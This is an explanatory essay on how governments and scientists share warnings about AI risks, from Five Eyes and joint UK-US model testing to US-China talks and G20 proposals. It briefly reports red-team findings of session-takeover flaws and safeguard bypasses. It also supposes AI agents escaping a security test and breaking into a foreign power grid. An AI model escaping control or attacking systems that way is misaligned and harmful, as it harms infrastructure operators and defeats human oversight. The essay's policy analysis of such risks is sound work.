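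China is stricter about software flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in 2023 that the ministry's system passes reports to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. The state may therefore learn of flaws before anyone has fixed them. An American company has good reason to worry about what would happen to a warning it sent to a Chinese partner.

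Foreign governments mostly deal with China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry, neither of which tests models. Foreign experts can approach the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities and research institutes formed in 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI institutes. The association mainly represents China abroad.

### What allies share

The most secret international channel is the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 agreement in which Britain and the United States promised to share most of the foreign communications they intercepted. A report marked for the five countries can reach cleared officials in all of them without a new negotiation. In October 2023 the heads of their domestic security services appeared together in public for the first time, at a meeting with technology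 companies in California, and warned about Chinese theft of research.

An agency that receives a report normally needs the originating country's permission to pass it on. If GCHQ learns that a group is using an American chatbot to plan an attack, the NSA may know within minutes, but the chatbot's maker may have to wait until London approves a version the company can see. Allies can also disagree about how intelligence will be used. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the story false.

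Joint testing of AI models involves fewer secrets. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. On one set of 40 hacking challenges, OpenAI's o1 solved 45%, while the best older model solved 35%. The institutes had different tests and strengths, so each could notice things the other missed.

There is some evidence that this work made products safer. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a model that could operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and the company changed some of those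 safeguards as a result. OpenAI chose which successes to publicise, but these are among the few public cases in which a government warning changed a frontier model.

### A network for comparing tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later, when Britain became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

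The network mostly works on how to test models. In its third joint exercise, members tried out ways to test AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, members discussed what they had learned. At about the same time, they finished their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities.

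This could make warnings easier to interpret. If Japan's institute told Canada's that a model had scored 60% on a biology test, Canada's institute would need to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how Japan's institute had marked its answers. Without those details, it couldn't tell whether the score was harmless or a sign of serious danger.

The guidance doesn't specify whom an institute should contact about that danger. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding sensitive test data and details of jailbreaks. That is sensible for publications, but an ally might need the withheld information to protect its own systems.

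### Scientific assessment in the open

The International AI Safety Report contains no secret information. Britain, 27 other countries and the EU launched it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China, advise its writers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates between them.

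The AI report's writers control its text, whereas governments must approve, line by line, the summaries for policymakers in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports. Governments that have approved a climate summary find it harder to dispute later, but a full round of climate reports takes five to seven years, far too long for AI. Time magazine reported that the US government backed the first full AI report but declined to back the second, which was still published.

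Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, praised the speed of the early work but thought its scope and membership too narrow. They also noted that AI's effects are harder to measure than those of climate change and more entangled in national rivalries. The United Nations has since created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI. Zelikow and colleagues had worried that political pressure and slow procedures would hamper such a panel.

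Open reports can give rival governments a common account of what is known. They can't include what a company has found in an unreleased model unless the company publishes it, so they are better suited to explaining known kinds of danger than to warning of new ones.

### Pugwash and the sealed boxes

Scientists from rival countries have sometimes talked when their governments couldn't. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. At the private Pugwash conferences that followed, participants spoke for themselves rather than their governments, though the Soviet authorities decided which Soviet scientists could attend.

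In 1962, a proposal by American and Soviet scientists reached their governments' talks on banning nuclear tests. The United States wanted inspectors to check that the Soviet Union wasn't secretly testing bombs underground, and the Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash conference that September, the scientists suggested sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that would record explosions without anyone having to live nearby. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year, but Kennedy's negotiators wanted more inspections. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

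The scientists found an option that neither government had to propose first, and it reached both leaders within three months. They couldn't settle how much risk of cheating each side would accept. Their influence is also hard to separate from that of official negotiators, some of whom attended the conferences.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a small equivalent for AI. Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others have held them since 2023 and have issued joint statements on dangers such as AI systems that copy themselves. Nuclear physicists in 1962 knew roughly how the other side's bombs worked, but the scientists at these meetings may not know what the leading companies' newest models can do, and those who do know usually have to keep it secret.

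### How an asteroid warning works

The International Asteroid Warning Network includes NASA, the European and Chinese space agencies, and Russian astronomers. It issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The members agreed on that threshold in advance, so nobody has to decide during a scare whether to trust the public with the news.

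A telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers thought it was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January the chance of an impact in December 2032 had passed 1%, and on 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network notified governments through the United Nations. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to 0.004% six days later.

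The odds rose and then fell because new measurements narrowed the asteroid's possible path, not because anyone had made a mistake. As a simplified example, suppose astronomers know the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, and the Earth is on that line. The chance of a hit is about 1%. If new measurements shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If further measurements shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls almost to zero. In most warnings of this kind, the odds will rise and then fall this way, and the network could explain this because its calculations were public. NASA and European teams had also calculated the odds separately from the same observations.

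An AI network could copy the agreed threshold and the separate calculations. Sharing data would be harder because only a company and its chosen testers can examine an unreleased model, whereas anyone with a good telescope can observe an asteroid.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI. The first talks were held that September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a separate channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

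US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release, and that the incident channel would let each warn the other promptly.

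Much of this remains vague. When the White House announced the incident channel, it didn't say when the channel would open, what would count as an incident or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, so none specifies which decisions it covers.

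### The case for exchange, and the security objection

Suppose AI agents in an American company's security test escape and break into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and suspect the NSA. Washington could use the incident channel to explain what happened, give the addresses the agents were using and help to shut them down. This would reveal little about how the model worked and might prevent retaliation for an attack that nobody ordered. But Washington would first have to know about the escape, and American companies were often slow to disclose the break-ins of 2026.

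Both countries also have an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists. If China's testers found that a freely downloadable model could help someone make a pathogen, American officials would want to know, regardless of who built the model.

The security objection is strongest against sharing details of tests. A list of questions for testing whether a model can help build a weapon also shows which steps matter most, and an effective jailbreak could help Chinese spies as well as Chinese defenders. As with the encryption weaknesses, even a warning without details shows a rival where to look. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying US models on an industrial scale. On 20 November Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and argued that the best defence was for American labs to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military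 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

China has its own reasons for suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed. Xi nevertheless called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

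A narrow channel would avoid most of the security objection. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The agreement didn't require them to share bomb designs. An AI version could cover AI agents that escape into the other country's systems, stolen models and attacks by third parties, and leave out test results unless both governments agreed to discuss a particular danger.

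A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Trade officials have led the AI talks so far, so the next tariff dispute might disrupt the channel between the two countries. Regular drills between named technical staff, in quiet periods as well as crises, would make it harder for either side to let the channel lapse unnoticed.

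### A small coalition or a wide agreement?

Philip Zelikow, a historian and former American diplomat, and his co-authors propose giving the most sensitive work to a small group of allies, starting with the British and American institutes and then expanding. The group's staff would study what hostile states or terrorists could do with the most advanced models, and would build models designed to do harm as part of that work. Intelligence agencies could then search for the signs the staff identified.

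Zelikow and colleagues don't assume that the Five Eyes should be the next members. That alliance was built to intercept communications, and its members have useful experience of protecting one another's secrets. But the makers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines are mostly in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These places could join a second, wider group of suppliers, as could China if it created an AI institute. A still wider group would share open science.

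The coalition could use secret evidence, and its small size would limit leaks. It would also create dangerous models to study them, which the essay itself calls morally challenging. Beijing could easily mistake that work for a weapons programme. The whole plan also depends on the United States remaining a reliable partner. Britain and the United States developed the atomic bomb together during the Second World War, but Congress cut off most of the cooperation in 1946, and it did not fully resume until 1958. The June order on Anthropic's models gave allies a more recent reason to worry.

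Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would include rival countries from the start. Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree that humans must stay in control of AI, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check them, and that AI should benefit the public. He has also offered other countries the British institute's expertise.

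A country outside the small coalition could learn more through the Compact, especially if it led governments to share incident reports. But the current proposal calls for developers to tell governments and the public about risks, and doesn't specify which foreign government should be told about an incident or how soon. The Compact would also be poorly suited to sharing secret intelligence, since anything sent to every G20 member would reach both the United States and Russia.

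Agreement will be difficult to reach. The G20 works by consensus and can't force members to keep their promises. The United States stayed away from the G20's 2025 summit and declined to join the declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

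Britain could pursue both plans. It has announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to defend critical infrastructure (Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*). It could share secret findings through that partnership and ask the G20 for a simple duty to notify other countries of incidents that might affect them. The summit isn't until 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long. The AI Security Institute is due to publish its proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
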